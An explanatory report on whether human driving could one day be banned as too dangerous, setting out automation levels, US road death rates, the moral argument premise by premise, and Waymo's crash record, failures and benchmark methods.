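# Banning human driving: whether people will become too dangerous to drive once machines drive better

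## What does it mean to say that human driving could become an unacceptable risk?

A ban on human driving would be a law that stops people from steering and controlling the speed of vehicles on public roads, and leaves that work to automated systems. Traffic now kills more than a million people a year worldwide, and people do nearly all the driving. Driverless cars, which need no person to take over, have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the city streets where they now run. If machines keep that lead, extend it to other roads and go on improving, a person who drives may one day expose everyone nearby to unnecessary danger. Some people conclude that the law should then forbid human driving, much as it already forbids drunk driving.

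The idea reached a wide public in March 2015 through Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla. On stage with the head of Nvidia, Musk called self-driving almost "a solved problem" and said that in the distant future "people may outlaw driving cars because it's too dangerous" (Fortune, 2015). A person, Musk added, could not go on driving "a two-ton death machine". Korosec (2015) reported that within hours Musk tweeted that Tesla was "strongly in favor of people being allowed to drive their cars". CIO's *Tesla's Elon Musk says driving may someday be illegal* quotes a second tweet, which said that once self-driving cars were safer, the public might outlaw the other kind, and added "Hopefully not."

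Eleven years later, the public debate is mostly about the earlier question of whether to allow driverless cars on the roads at all. In Reason's *The war on self-driving cars will kill people* (2026), John Stossel attacks politicians who oppose Waymo, the largest American driverless-taxi company, despite its low rate of injury claims. Slotkin (2026) argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that safer cars are spreading more slowly because drivers believe they are better than average. A more sceptical July 2026 headline in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Archives* says that Waymo beats human drivers but that this bar is "way too low".

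### Levels of automation

Many cars on sale can steer themselves for a while, but most of them are not driverless. SAE International's engineering standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the usual scale, from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 the car offers only warnings and momentary help, such as emergency braking. At level 1 it controls either steering or speed. At level 2, or partial automation, it controls both, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, says the person remains fully responsible for driving at all three levels.

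According to *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the trade association Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a system at level 3 or above performs the whole driving task while it is switched on. A level 3 system can still require a person to take over. A level 4 system doesn't need anyone to take over, but it works only within a set area and set conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. A level 5 system would have no such limits. The driverless cars now in service are level 4.

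Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that automation levels describe features, not whole vehicles. A car might steer itself at level 2 on a motorway but give its driver only warnings in town. So any claim that "machines drive better than people" needs to specify where and under what conditions. A level 2 car also cannot serve as the safer alternative to human driving, because it depends on a human's attention.

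### How many people die

The World Health Organization (WHO) release *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026) puts the number of road deaths worldwide in 2025 at 1.16 million. The 21% is the fall in deaths per head of population between 2011 and 2025, while the number of deaths fell by 9%, according to iRAP's *WHO new data*. More than half of the dead were walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle. Low- and middle-income countries have 92% of road deaths but only about 60% of the world's vehicles, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026). Replacing the vehicle fleet with driverless cars would be hardest to pay for in many of these countries.

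American records include miles driven as well as deaths, which allows a finer calculation. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates 36,640 deaths in 2025, down from 39,254 in 2024. That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles (a vehicle mile is one vehicle travelling one mile), and only 2014 had a lower rate, at 1.08. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 16,750 deaths for January to June 2026, a rate of 1.02, down from 1.05 in the same months of 2025.

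The longer record, in NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), starts at 3.35 deaths per 100 million miles in 1975. A mile of American driving is now about a third as deadly as it was then. The rate reflects seat belts, car bodies, road design and emergency medicine as well as how people drive. Behaviour still matters a great deal, since the rate jumped from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.38 in 2021, during the pandemic, when the cars and the roads had hardly changed.

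### What one driver adds

FHWA's *Our Nation’s Highways 2026* (2026), from the Federal Highway Administration, counts 240 million licensed drivers in the United States and an average of 13,735 miles for each of them in 2024. Multiply that by the 2025 death rate:

13,735 × 1.10 ÷ 100,000,000 ≈ 0.00015

An average driver adds about one death per 6,600 years of driving. At a constant rate, sixty years of driving carries roughly a 1 in 110 chance of one death. This figure is crude because the mileage average spreads lorry and delivery miles over everyone with a licence, and the deaths counted include the driver's own.

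An argument about endangering others should exclude the driver's own death and count only third-party risk, the chance of killing someone who did not choose that driver. Nobody publishes this number in quite the form needed, but death counts put rough limits on it. Of the 39,254 people who died in crashes in 2024, 8,553 were outside any vehicle, mostly pedestrians. NHTSA tables divide the other 30,701 into 13,479 who died in single-vehicle crashes and 17,222 who died in multi-vehicle crashes. The 13,479, about a third of the total, are excluded because they were driving or riding with the driver. A low count of third-party deaths includes only the 8,553 people outside vehicles. A high count adds everyone who died in a multi-vehicle crash, for a total of 25,775, which assumes the other driver was always to blame.

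| Deaths counted | Share of 2024 deaths | Average driver, one year | Average driver, sixty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1 in 6,600 | 1 in 110 |
| Third-party, high count | 66% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 170 |
| Third-party, low count | 22% | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 510 |

The true figure probably lies between the last two rows, because in many two-car crashes the person who dies is the one who caused the crash.

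These are averages, and drivers differ a lot. According to NHTSA's overview, 30% of the 2024 deaths were in crashes in which a driver was over the American alcohol limit, and 29% were in crashes that involved speeding (the two groups overlap). Without the alcohol-related deaths, the 2024 rate drops from 1.19 to about 0.83 deaths per 100 million miles. Drunk drivers cover only a small share of all miles, so 0.83 is a fair guess at the rate for everyone else. A sober driver who keeps to the speed limit poses less danger than the average in the table, but a general ban would restrict that driver just as much as a drunk one.

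### The argument, premise by premise

With the numbers in place, the case for a ban looks like this:

1. Machines drive more safely than people, or soon will, and they keep improving.
2. People's driving gets worse as machines take over more of it, or stays about the same.
3. Human driving endangers people who did not choose the driver.
4. A driverless car can make the same trip with less danger, at a cost people can bear.
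5. It is wrong to impose a serious danger on others when a much safer way of doing the same thing is available at a bearable cost.
6. The law should enforce that duty by ending human driving, rather than by charging for the risk or restricting it.

One version of the argument adds that machines might safely travel faster or closer together if no humans were driving, and the time saved would partly make up for people's lost freedom.

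The first three premises are factual, and crash records or tests of driving skill could in principle settle them. The fourth is mostly factual, though "can bear" involves a judgement about how much money and inconvenience is too much. The fifth is moral, and people who agree on every crash statistic can still disagree about it, as philosophers do. The sixth is a claim about good law and needs its own defence, because many wrong acts are legal and a ban has drawbacks that a moral duty does not.

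The argument does not need its second premise, because people can become more dangerous relative to machines without becoming worse drivers. Suppose human drivers stay at the 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles while the rate for machines falls from 0.20 to 0.10 (both machine rates are invented for illustration). People would go from 5.5 to 11 times as dangerous as machines. That ratio could rise even if people became safer drivers.

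The ratio makes the case look stronger than it is, however. In that example, the lives that a switch to machines would save rise only from 0.90 to 1.00 per 100 million miles. At the mileage Americans drove in 2025, that is about 3,300 more lives a year, a large number but far short of a doubling. However good machines become, they cannot save more lives per mile than human driving takes. That limit would rise, and the case would grow stronger, only if people became worse drivers. If they don't, the case rests on a danger no larger than the one people live with today.

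### Too many deaths, or more than necessary

If human driving were exactly as dangerous in 2040 as it is now, why should it become unacceptable?

A risk can be unacceptable in absolute terms, because it kills too many people whatever the alternatives. The head of the WHO took the strictest form of this view in July 2026, saying of road deaths that "none are acceptable". A risk can also be unacceptable relative to an alternative, because people could get the same benefit with less harm. For example, operating with unwashed hands was normal practice for a surgeon in 1800 but would be negligent today, even if the infection rate were the same, because soap and the reasons for using it are now available to everyone.

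The argument for a ban needs the relative sense. In absolute terms the American case is getting weaker, since the death rate has fallen every year since 2021. The absolute standard also gives no particular reason to remove human drivers, because if no road death is acceptable, a driverless car that occasionally kills someone fails too. The road safety declaration that UN member states adopted in July 2026 takes a "safe system" approach, which assumes that people will always make mistakes and tries to make those mistakes survivable through better roads, vehicles and speed limits rather than by removing human drivers.

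The relative argument applies only where the alternative is available, though. Driverless cars built their safety record on city streets, but 48% of the Americans who died in or on vehicles in 2024 died in rural areas. The argument does not yet apply on a country road that no driverless car serves, or to someone who cannot afford one. Where a train or bus makes the same trip at even lower risk, premise 5 would also count against taking a driverless car.

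### Forms of ban

"Ban" can mean several different laws, and some need much less of the argument to be true than others.

The broadest ban would forbid human driving on every public road. In the United States, it would affect 240 million licence holders, 87% of the population aged 16 and over. Lawmakers would also have to decide how to treat motorcycles, for which a driverless car is a poor replacement. Motorcyclists account for nearly a third of road deaths worldwide.

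A ban on selling manually driven cars would still let people drive existing ones, so human drivers and machines would share the road for years. Musk expected this in 2015, when, according to Korosec, he told the Nvidia audience that there would be "legacy cars on the road for some time".

A narrower law would stop people from overriding a car that can drive itself. Newly Possible separates trips on which "you may drive if you want" from trips on which "you may not drive", and this law would move trips from the first group to the second. Premise 4 is easiest to satisfy here, since the safer alternative is the car the person is already in. But the law could also stop a person from stepping in when the system makes a mistake.

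The last form would close certain roads to human drivers, such as fast motorways or city centres. It suits the trade for higher speeds, which requires removing human drivers from some roads but not all. In the United States, long-distance routes are the natural candidates, because trips of 50 miles or more are only 3% of personal vehicle trips but 29% of the miles. Trips under 5 miles are 46% of trips but only 9% of the miles. The safety gain would be limited even if every road with a speed limit of 60 miles per hour or more were closed to human drivers, because only 23% of the Americans who died in or on vehicles in 2024 died on those roads.

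## How do machines perceive and predict traffic, and where do they still fail?

Whether machines can extend their lead over people from city streets to other roads depends on how they drive, most of which can be illustrated by one hazard, a child running into the road. At about 8:30 in the morning on 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, got out of a car queueing near a school and ran into the road between that car and the large SUV in front of it. A Waymo with nobody on board was coming the other way at 17 miles per hour (mph). It braked but still hit her, causing minor injuries, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes in the United States.

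### From the first glimpse to the brakes

A Waymo carries cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record colour, so the software can use them to read traffic lights and brake lights, but they struggle with glare and darkness. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure the precise distance to each surface they hit. Radar does something similar with radio waves, producing a coarser picture, but it works in fog and measures speed directly. Together the sensors cover every direction at once, while a person sees sharply in only a small area and has to look in the right place. Neither the sensors nor a person can see through an SUV, though. In one case, an SUV hid a child until she began to step out, and Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its system detected her immediately at that point.

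The software next finds objects in the raw readings, classifies each one as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a vehicle, draws a box around it and follows the box over time to work out its heading and speed. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a research model at Waymo that receives the position, heading, speed and size of each road user over the past five seconds, along with the lines of the road and the state of the traffic lights. These inputs leave out a lot, such as a car door opening outside a school at drop-off time, which may lead a person to expect a child before any child is visible.

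What the child will do next is uncertain, so the software forecasts several paths for each road user and gives each path a probability. For a child at the edge of the road it might put 60% on running straight across, 30% on stopping and 10% on turning back (the numbers are invented). The Waymo research model does this much as a language model writes a sentence. It predicts the next small movement of up to eight road users, given everything that has happened so far, and repeats until it has a future 11 seconds long:

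P(whole future) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

The model can predict a different future each time it runs, so the researchers ran it 64 times for each scene and grouped the results into 12 typical paths, each with a probability. People also anticipate what other road users will do, but they can attend to only a few at a time.

In simulations, the model also generated 128 possible paths for the car itself. The planner picked the path closest on average to all the others, with a bonus for getting further along the route. The car followed only the first tenth of a second of that path before planning again, so if a child appeared, it would not have to finish the old plan.

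Human drivers take much longer to respond. Marc Green's review *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000) put the time from signal to brake pedal at 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for drivers who know exactly when and where the signal will come. It rises to about 1.25 seconds for the brake lights of the car ahead, and to about 1.5 seconds when something suddenly moves into the car's path.

In Santa Monica, the Waymo slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. Waymo says its model of a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. We can roughly check this, because hard braking over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of a car's speed. The square of the Waymo's speed fell by at least 17² − 6² = 253, and the modelled human's by 17² − 14² = 93, so the modelled human braked over little more than a third of the distance. On a dry road, that means starting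 to brake about 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo did. That is very quick for a human, and by Green's figures a surprised driver would probably have hit the child before touching the brake.

But by the same arithmetic, a Waymo travelling at 15 mph would have stopped short of her if she had appeared at the same distance, because the square of 15 is 225, which is less than 253. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before it. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) opened a federal investigation five days after the crash into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby.

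So perception and braking worked well, and the open question is whether the car judged its speed well. Some people would have crept past that queue at 10 mph, and others would have driven at the limit. Waymo's comparison doesn't show which is typical, because it assumes a human driver in "this same situation", presumably also at 17 mph. This was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

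### Why the machines have improved

One reason is that Waymo can use the experience of its whole fleet to improve the software in every car. By the end of June 2026, the fleet had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, roughly 330 times as far as the average American driver goes in sixty years.

Engineers can use simulation to learn from crashes that were avoided. According to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, Google's 2015 report to California covered 424,331 miles, during which test drivers had to take over 69 times for safety reasons. Google replayed those takeovers in a simulator and estimated that 13 would have ended in contact with another object if the driver had done nothing. Engineers then used the cases to change the software.

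The models have also grown, and the Waymo scaling study measured how much that helps. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, from 900,000 to 118 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 447,000 hours of driving. They used seven amounts of computing power, the largest more than a hundred times the smallest. Forecasting error fell steadily as computing power grew, for cars, pedestrians and cyclists alike. Added computing power helped most when the model grew about 1.5 times as fast as the data. For ten times the computing power, their fitted exponents imply a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many training examples.

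The curve was also starting to flatten. The researchers got a much better fit when they added a constant to the usual formula:

error = a × C^b + floor

Here C is computing power, b is negative, and the floor is the error that would remain with unlimited computing power. The floor could exist because people are partly unpredictable, in which case no machine will ever forecast them perfectly. It could also come from limited data or from detail lost between perception and forecasting. The researchers leave the cause open, but it matters for the idea that machines will improve indefinitely while human drivers do not.

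Better forecasts do not automatically make a safer driver. Several earlier studies found that models with lower forecasting error did not drive better. To test this, the Waymo team adapted the models to steer a simulated car through 30-second scenes, and the number of failed scenes fell as computing power grew. This is good evidence that scale improves driving in simulation, but not about crashes on real roads. A scene counted as failed if the car collided, or if it got much further or much less far than the human driver had in the same scene. The training data came entirely from people driving Waymo's vehicles, so a car does well on the test mostly by driving like a trained professional. Nobody has shown on public roads that a given drop in forecasting error produces a given drop in crashes.

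Machines can also share what they learn. Skeptic argues that this gives them a lasting advantage, because a person who illegally passes a school bus may not learn from it, while one software update can correct thousands of cars at once. Waymo's trouble with school buses is a good test of that argument.

### Stopped school buses

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo drove around a stopped bus while students were getting off. The fleet was then covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

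Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 and explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). (A recall of a driverless car is usually a software change that the company makes remotely.) A software release dated 20 August 2025 had changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. The sensors detected the bus correctly. The error began in prediction and led to an error of judgment, because the software gave clearing the road priority over staying stopped. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

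The episode partly supports Skeptic's argument, since Waymo updated every affected car in 12 days. But a single software release had also introduced the fault in all of them. Waymo presumably made the August change because it improved prediction overall, which is another reason to doubt that better forecasts mean better driving in every situation.

The repair was also incomplete. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymos because most of the school-bus incidents had happened after the company said the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according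 to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). If that is true, later changes may have worked better, although police do not cite every violation.

### Floods, roadworks and police

A self-driving car can detect a hazard and still drive into it. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it into Salado Creek (Navarro and Clayton, 2026, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*). Another Waymo had run into floodwater in the city about two weeks earlier (Electrek, 2026). People also drown after driving into floodwater. Waymo first responded by keeping its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it described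 this as an interim measure while it developed a final remedy.

Freeways, the American equivalent of motorways, have caused more persistent trouble. In April 2026 six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks. On 18 May seven more, in the San Francisco Bay Area, passed between cones into lanes where crews were working. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software sometimes failed to recognise the roadworks and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The first is a failure of perception and the second a failure of judgment. In the second case, a car might swerve away from a fast vehicle into a closed lane and endanger the people working there.

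Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo made another change on 6 November, and Wilkins says three more cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) describes three cars entering a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. These may be the same three cars, in which case one of the dates is wrong. The incident would show that the new fix had failed only if it happened after the 6 November change.

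The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from all California freeways starting 11 November, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The department also cited an incident on Highway 280, where a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers during a traffic break, in which police vehicles hold back the cars behind them. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt near the Route 101 closure and that its cars hit nothing.

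On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The second fault resembles the school-bus fault, in which a car correctly stopped but then moved off too soon.

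In most of these failures, the cars were good at avoiding collisions but bad at recognizing what the situation required. The law protects children near buses and workers behind cones by requiring drivers to stay stopped or keep out, even when the way looks clear. Such scenes are also rare in ordinary driving. The Waymo scaling study suggested that driving models need so much data because they must learn uncommon situations. Its dataset already included roadworks and emergency vehicles, yet Waymo's cars still struggled with both in 2026.

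### What remote staff do

A driverless car can get remote assistance, in which a person in an office gives it information or advice while the car still does the driving. After the Santa Monica crash, a Waymo agent in Novi, Michigan, phoned the emergency services and then gave the car directions to the kerb.

Remote staff make mistakes too. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading students. It sent them the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent answered "No", although the lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car then drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also records that five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop.

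Waymo's safety record includes the work of human helpers, which makes it harder to say exactly what "machines drive better" means. The company's July recall added more remote assistance for cars that stray into roadworks. California regulators also rely on people being available to help. Rules approved in April 2026 require companies to answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A ban on human driving would therefore still leave people assisting cars remotely, seeing the road only through a screen.

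### Limits on area and weather

When something goes wrong, the quickest remedy is often to restrict where, or in what conditions, driverless cars may operate, as Waymo did after the flood. This is sensible engineering, but it complicates comparisons with human drivers. A driverless fleet can stay off a road on nights when it would drive badly, while people mostly drive anyway, and their crashes on those nights are included in the human crash rate. A fair comparison has to cover the same roads and, ideally, the same weather.

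Waymo's published comparison with human crash rates covers only surface streets in five urban areas, so it doesn't measure safety on freeways, in snowbound towns or on unlit country roads. Lighting may be a separate weakness. Skeptic reports a 2024 study in which cars with automated or driver-assistance systems had lower accident odds than human-driven cars in most conditions, but higher odds at dawn and dusk and when turning. That study mixed driverless cars with cars that a person must supervise, so it is weak evidence about Waymo.

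Freeways still limit where driverless cars can operate. One of the narrower bans on human driving would start by closing fast roads to people, but in November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Before that, Waymo used freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), though other reports count 15 cities. After the ban, the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. It was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in California, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

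## How much safer than people are driverless cars today?

Waymo's trouble with school buses and closed freeway lanes barely shows in its crash record, because the cars seldom hit anything in those incidents and the record excludes freeways. Its record on ordinary city streets is very good. The latest figures, which Waymo announced on 24 September 2026, cover 271.3 million rider-only miles through the end of June in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's cars were in 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same miles.

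| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone killed or seriously injured | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

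Waymo publishes the first three rows as rates and percentages, and the counts here are calculated from them. Per million miles, Waymo's cars had 0.01 serious crashes where people would have had 0.21, and 0.67 injury crashes where people would have had 3.77. Waymo's total includes every crash, whoever caused it, such as when a drunk driver hits a Waymo at a red light.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

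The human benchmark is an estimate of the crash rate people would have if they drove the same miles in the same places, and the percentages are only as accurate as that estimate. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and state mileage figures for the counties where the cars run, then keep only passenger vehicles and exclude freeway driving.

They then count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts its own vehicles in crashes, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure makes the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

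Police records also miss unreported crashes, which NHTSA estimates make up 32% of injury crashes. Waymo raises its injury benchmark to account for them. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%. The 32% is a national average, and the share may be higher or lower in any one city. Waymo makes no such correction for serious-injury or airbag crashes, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

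The last step weights the benchmark to match where Waymo drives. Suppose a city has a quiet district with 2 injury crashes per million miles and a dense one with 6 (the numbers are invented). If people do 80% of their driving in the quiet district, the city average is 2.8. If Waymo does 75% of its driving in the dense one, the fair comparison is 5.0. The researchers can't make the same adjustment for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages, although people crash more often late at night.

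Waymo's injury rate varies much less between cities than the benchmark for human drivers does. Waymo's rate runs from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the benchmark runs from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Most of the difference between Waymo's 65% advantage in Los Angeles and its 90% advantage in San Francisco therefore comes from the benchmark.

### What three crashes can prove

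Three is a small number, and luck moves small numbers a lot. If cars of a given quality would average λ serious crashes over this distance, the chance of seeing exactly k of them is, by the Poisson formula that Waymo also uses:

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

A count of 3 serious crashes is consistent with a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, the usual 95% range. If the true average were 8.8, a fleet would have 3 or fewer crashes only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.6, the fleet would have 3 or more only 2.5% of the time. These limits are 1% and 15% of the expected 58 crashes, so Waymo's real advantage in serious crashes could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, a wide range around the published 95%.

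Even the low end of that range is a large advantage. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as the benchmark, they would have 3 or fewer serious crashes only about twice in a billion trillion tries. The range accounts for luck in Waymo's count but not for errors in the benchmark. But the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high to erase the advantage.

### Why the death rate is still open

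Waymo gives no separate figure for fatal crashes, saying it has not driven far enough for a difference to show. At the 2025 American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would bring about 3 deaths, too few to show a difference.

That figure may be a little low because it counts deaths, and a fatal crash between two cars should count once for each car when the unit is a crashed vehicle. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) cites a calculation that an automated car would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 99% confidence, that it has a lower rate of fatal crashes than people do. The calculation works only if people have about 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. They would then be expected to have about 4.6 over 300 million miles, and the chance of having none would be e^(−4.6), or about 1%. At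 that rate, people would have had about 4 fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage.

The 3 serious crashes include any fatal ones, so Waymo's own count of fatal crashes is between 0 and 3, unless a police report is still pending. The next table gives the highest death rate consistent with each count.

| Fatal crashes, if there were | Highest rate in the 95% range, if people would have had 3 | Highest rate, if people would have had 4.2 |
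|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 times the human rate | 0.9 times |
| 1 | 1.9 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 2.9 times | 2.1 times |

Even using the higher estimate of how many fatal crashes to expect at the human rate, Waymos would have to have been in none for the data to rule out, at the usual level of confidence, that they are in fatal crashes as often as people are. With one fatal crash, the data would fit a rate nearly twice the human one, but also a rate a hundredth of it.

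Suppose driverless cars have 80% fewer fatal crashes than people. Over 800 million miles, people would cause about 8.8 deaths and the cars about 1.8. A count of 3 or fewer deaths for the cars would be enough to show that they do better, and the chance of a count that low would be about 90%. In June 2026, Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, the remaining 530 million miles would take about two and a half years, or less if the fleet keeps growing.

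Waymo simulated fatal crashes that had happened between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but a test based on human crashes can't include the new kinds of crash that machines might cause.

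### The crashes that remain

Waymo's advantage is uneven across types of crash. In the table, a secondary crash is one that follows from an earlier collision.

| Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
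| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the human total. Excluding those, Waymo has 95 injury crashes, 89% fewer than the 855 that human drivers would have had.

In most of Waymo's 88 crashes, another vehicle probably hit the Waymo from behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found a similar pattern without using mileage. It compared how often cars strike another car from behind with how often they are struck. Across all human drivers that ratio is 1, because every rear-end crash has one car that strikes and one that is struck.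 For driverless cars from all the companies that filed federal reports, the ratio in the more severe crashes was 0.12 (95% range 0.05 to 0.23), or about one strike for every eight times they were struck. If the same ratio held for Waymo's 88 crashes, Waymo's car was the one that struck in nine or ten of them.

A driverless car could still provoke rear-end crashes by braking when the person behind doesn't expect it. Jang looked for this in data on how the cars were moving at impact and found no sign of it. Driverless cars were also hit 40% less often than cars with human drivers, which would be surprising if they braked erratically. But unexpected braking may still cause some crashes, since a car that drove more smoothly might be hit even less often.

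These crashes matter for a ban because human drivers cause most of them. If machines had also been driving the cars behind, many of the 88 would presumably not have happened. A driverless car's crash rate in mixed traffic depends partly on the people driving around it, so its record today probably understates how safe it would be on a road without human drivers.

### Whether the lead is growing

The case for a ban relies on the idea that machines keep improving, and Waymo's airbag figures support that idea. An older calculation on the company's data page uses 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The total is now 80 in 271.3 million, so the cars had 46 in the latest 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million, about half the earlier rate. Easier streets don't explain the drop, because the human benchmark for the two mileages is nearly the same (1.65 and 1.61). The 95% ranges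 around the two rates don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain it either. Changes in how Waymo classifies crashes could account for some of the drop.

The reduction in injury crashes has changed less over time. According to Jang, a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million rider-only miles found 80% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, and the figure is now 82%. Crashes that others cause may explain the difference, because better software can do a lot to prevent a collision at an intersection but not much to prevent a driver who is looking at a phone from hitting the car from behind.

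### Checks from outside the company

Critics object that Waymo evaluates its own safety. The company chose which outcomes to measure, built the benchmark and employs the analysts. But it also publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes so that others can check its calculations, and the crash reports are required by federal rules.

Waymo's methods have also been peer reviewed. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) covered 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They sorted crashes into eleven types and compared the rate of each with a human benchmark based on police records and state mileage data, weighted by location as on the data page. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's own researchers conducted the study, so it does more to address doubts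 about the method than doubts about independence.

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, analyzed federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. Companies had to include minor scrapes that ordinary drivers would not mention to the police, so the researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. They counted 22% of the 736 crashes as reportable. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, with an uncertainty range of about 60% to 76% based on the count of 64 crashes.

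The IIHS test is stricter for Waymo than for human drivers because it counts every Waymo crash that should have been reported, but only the human crashes that were reported. About half of all crashes go unreported. The test still found that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, almost exactly Waymo's own result.

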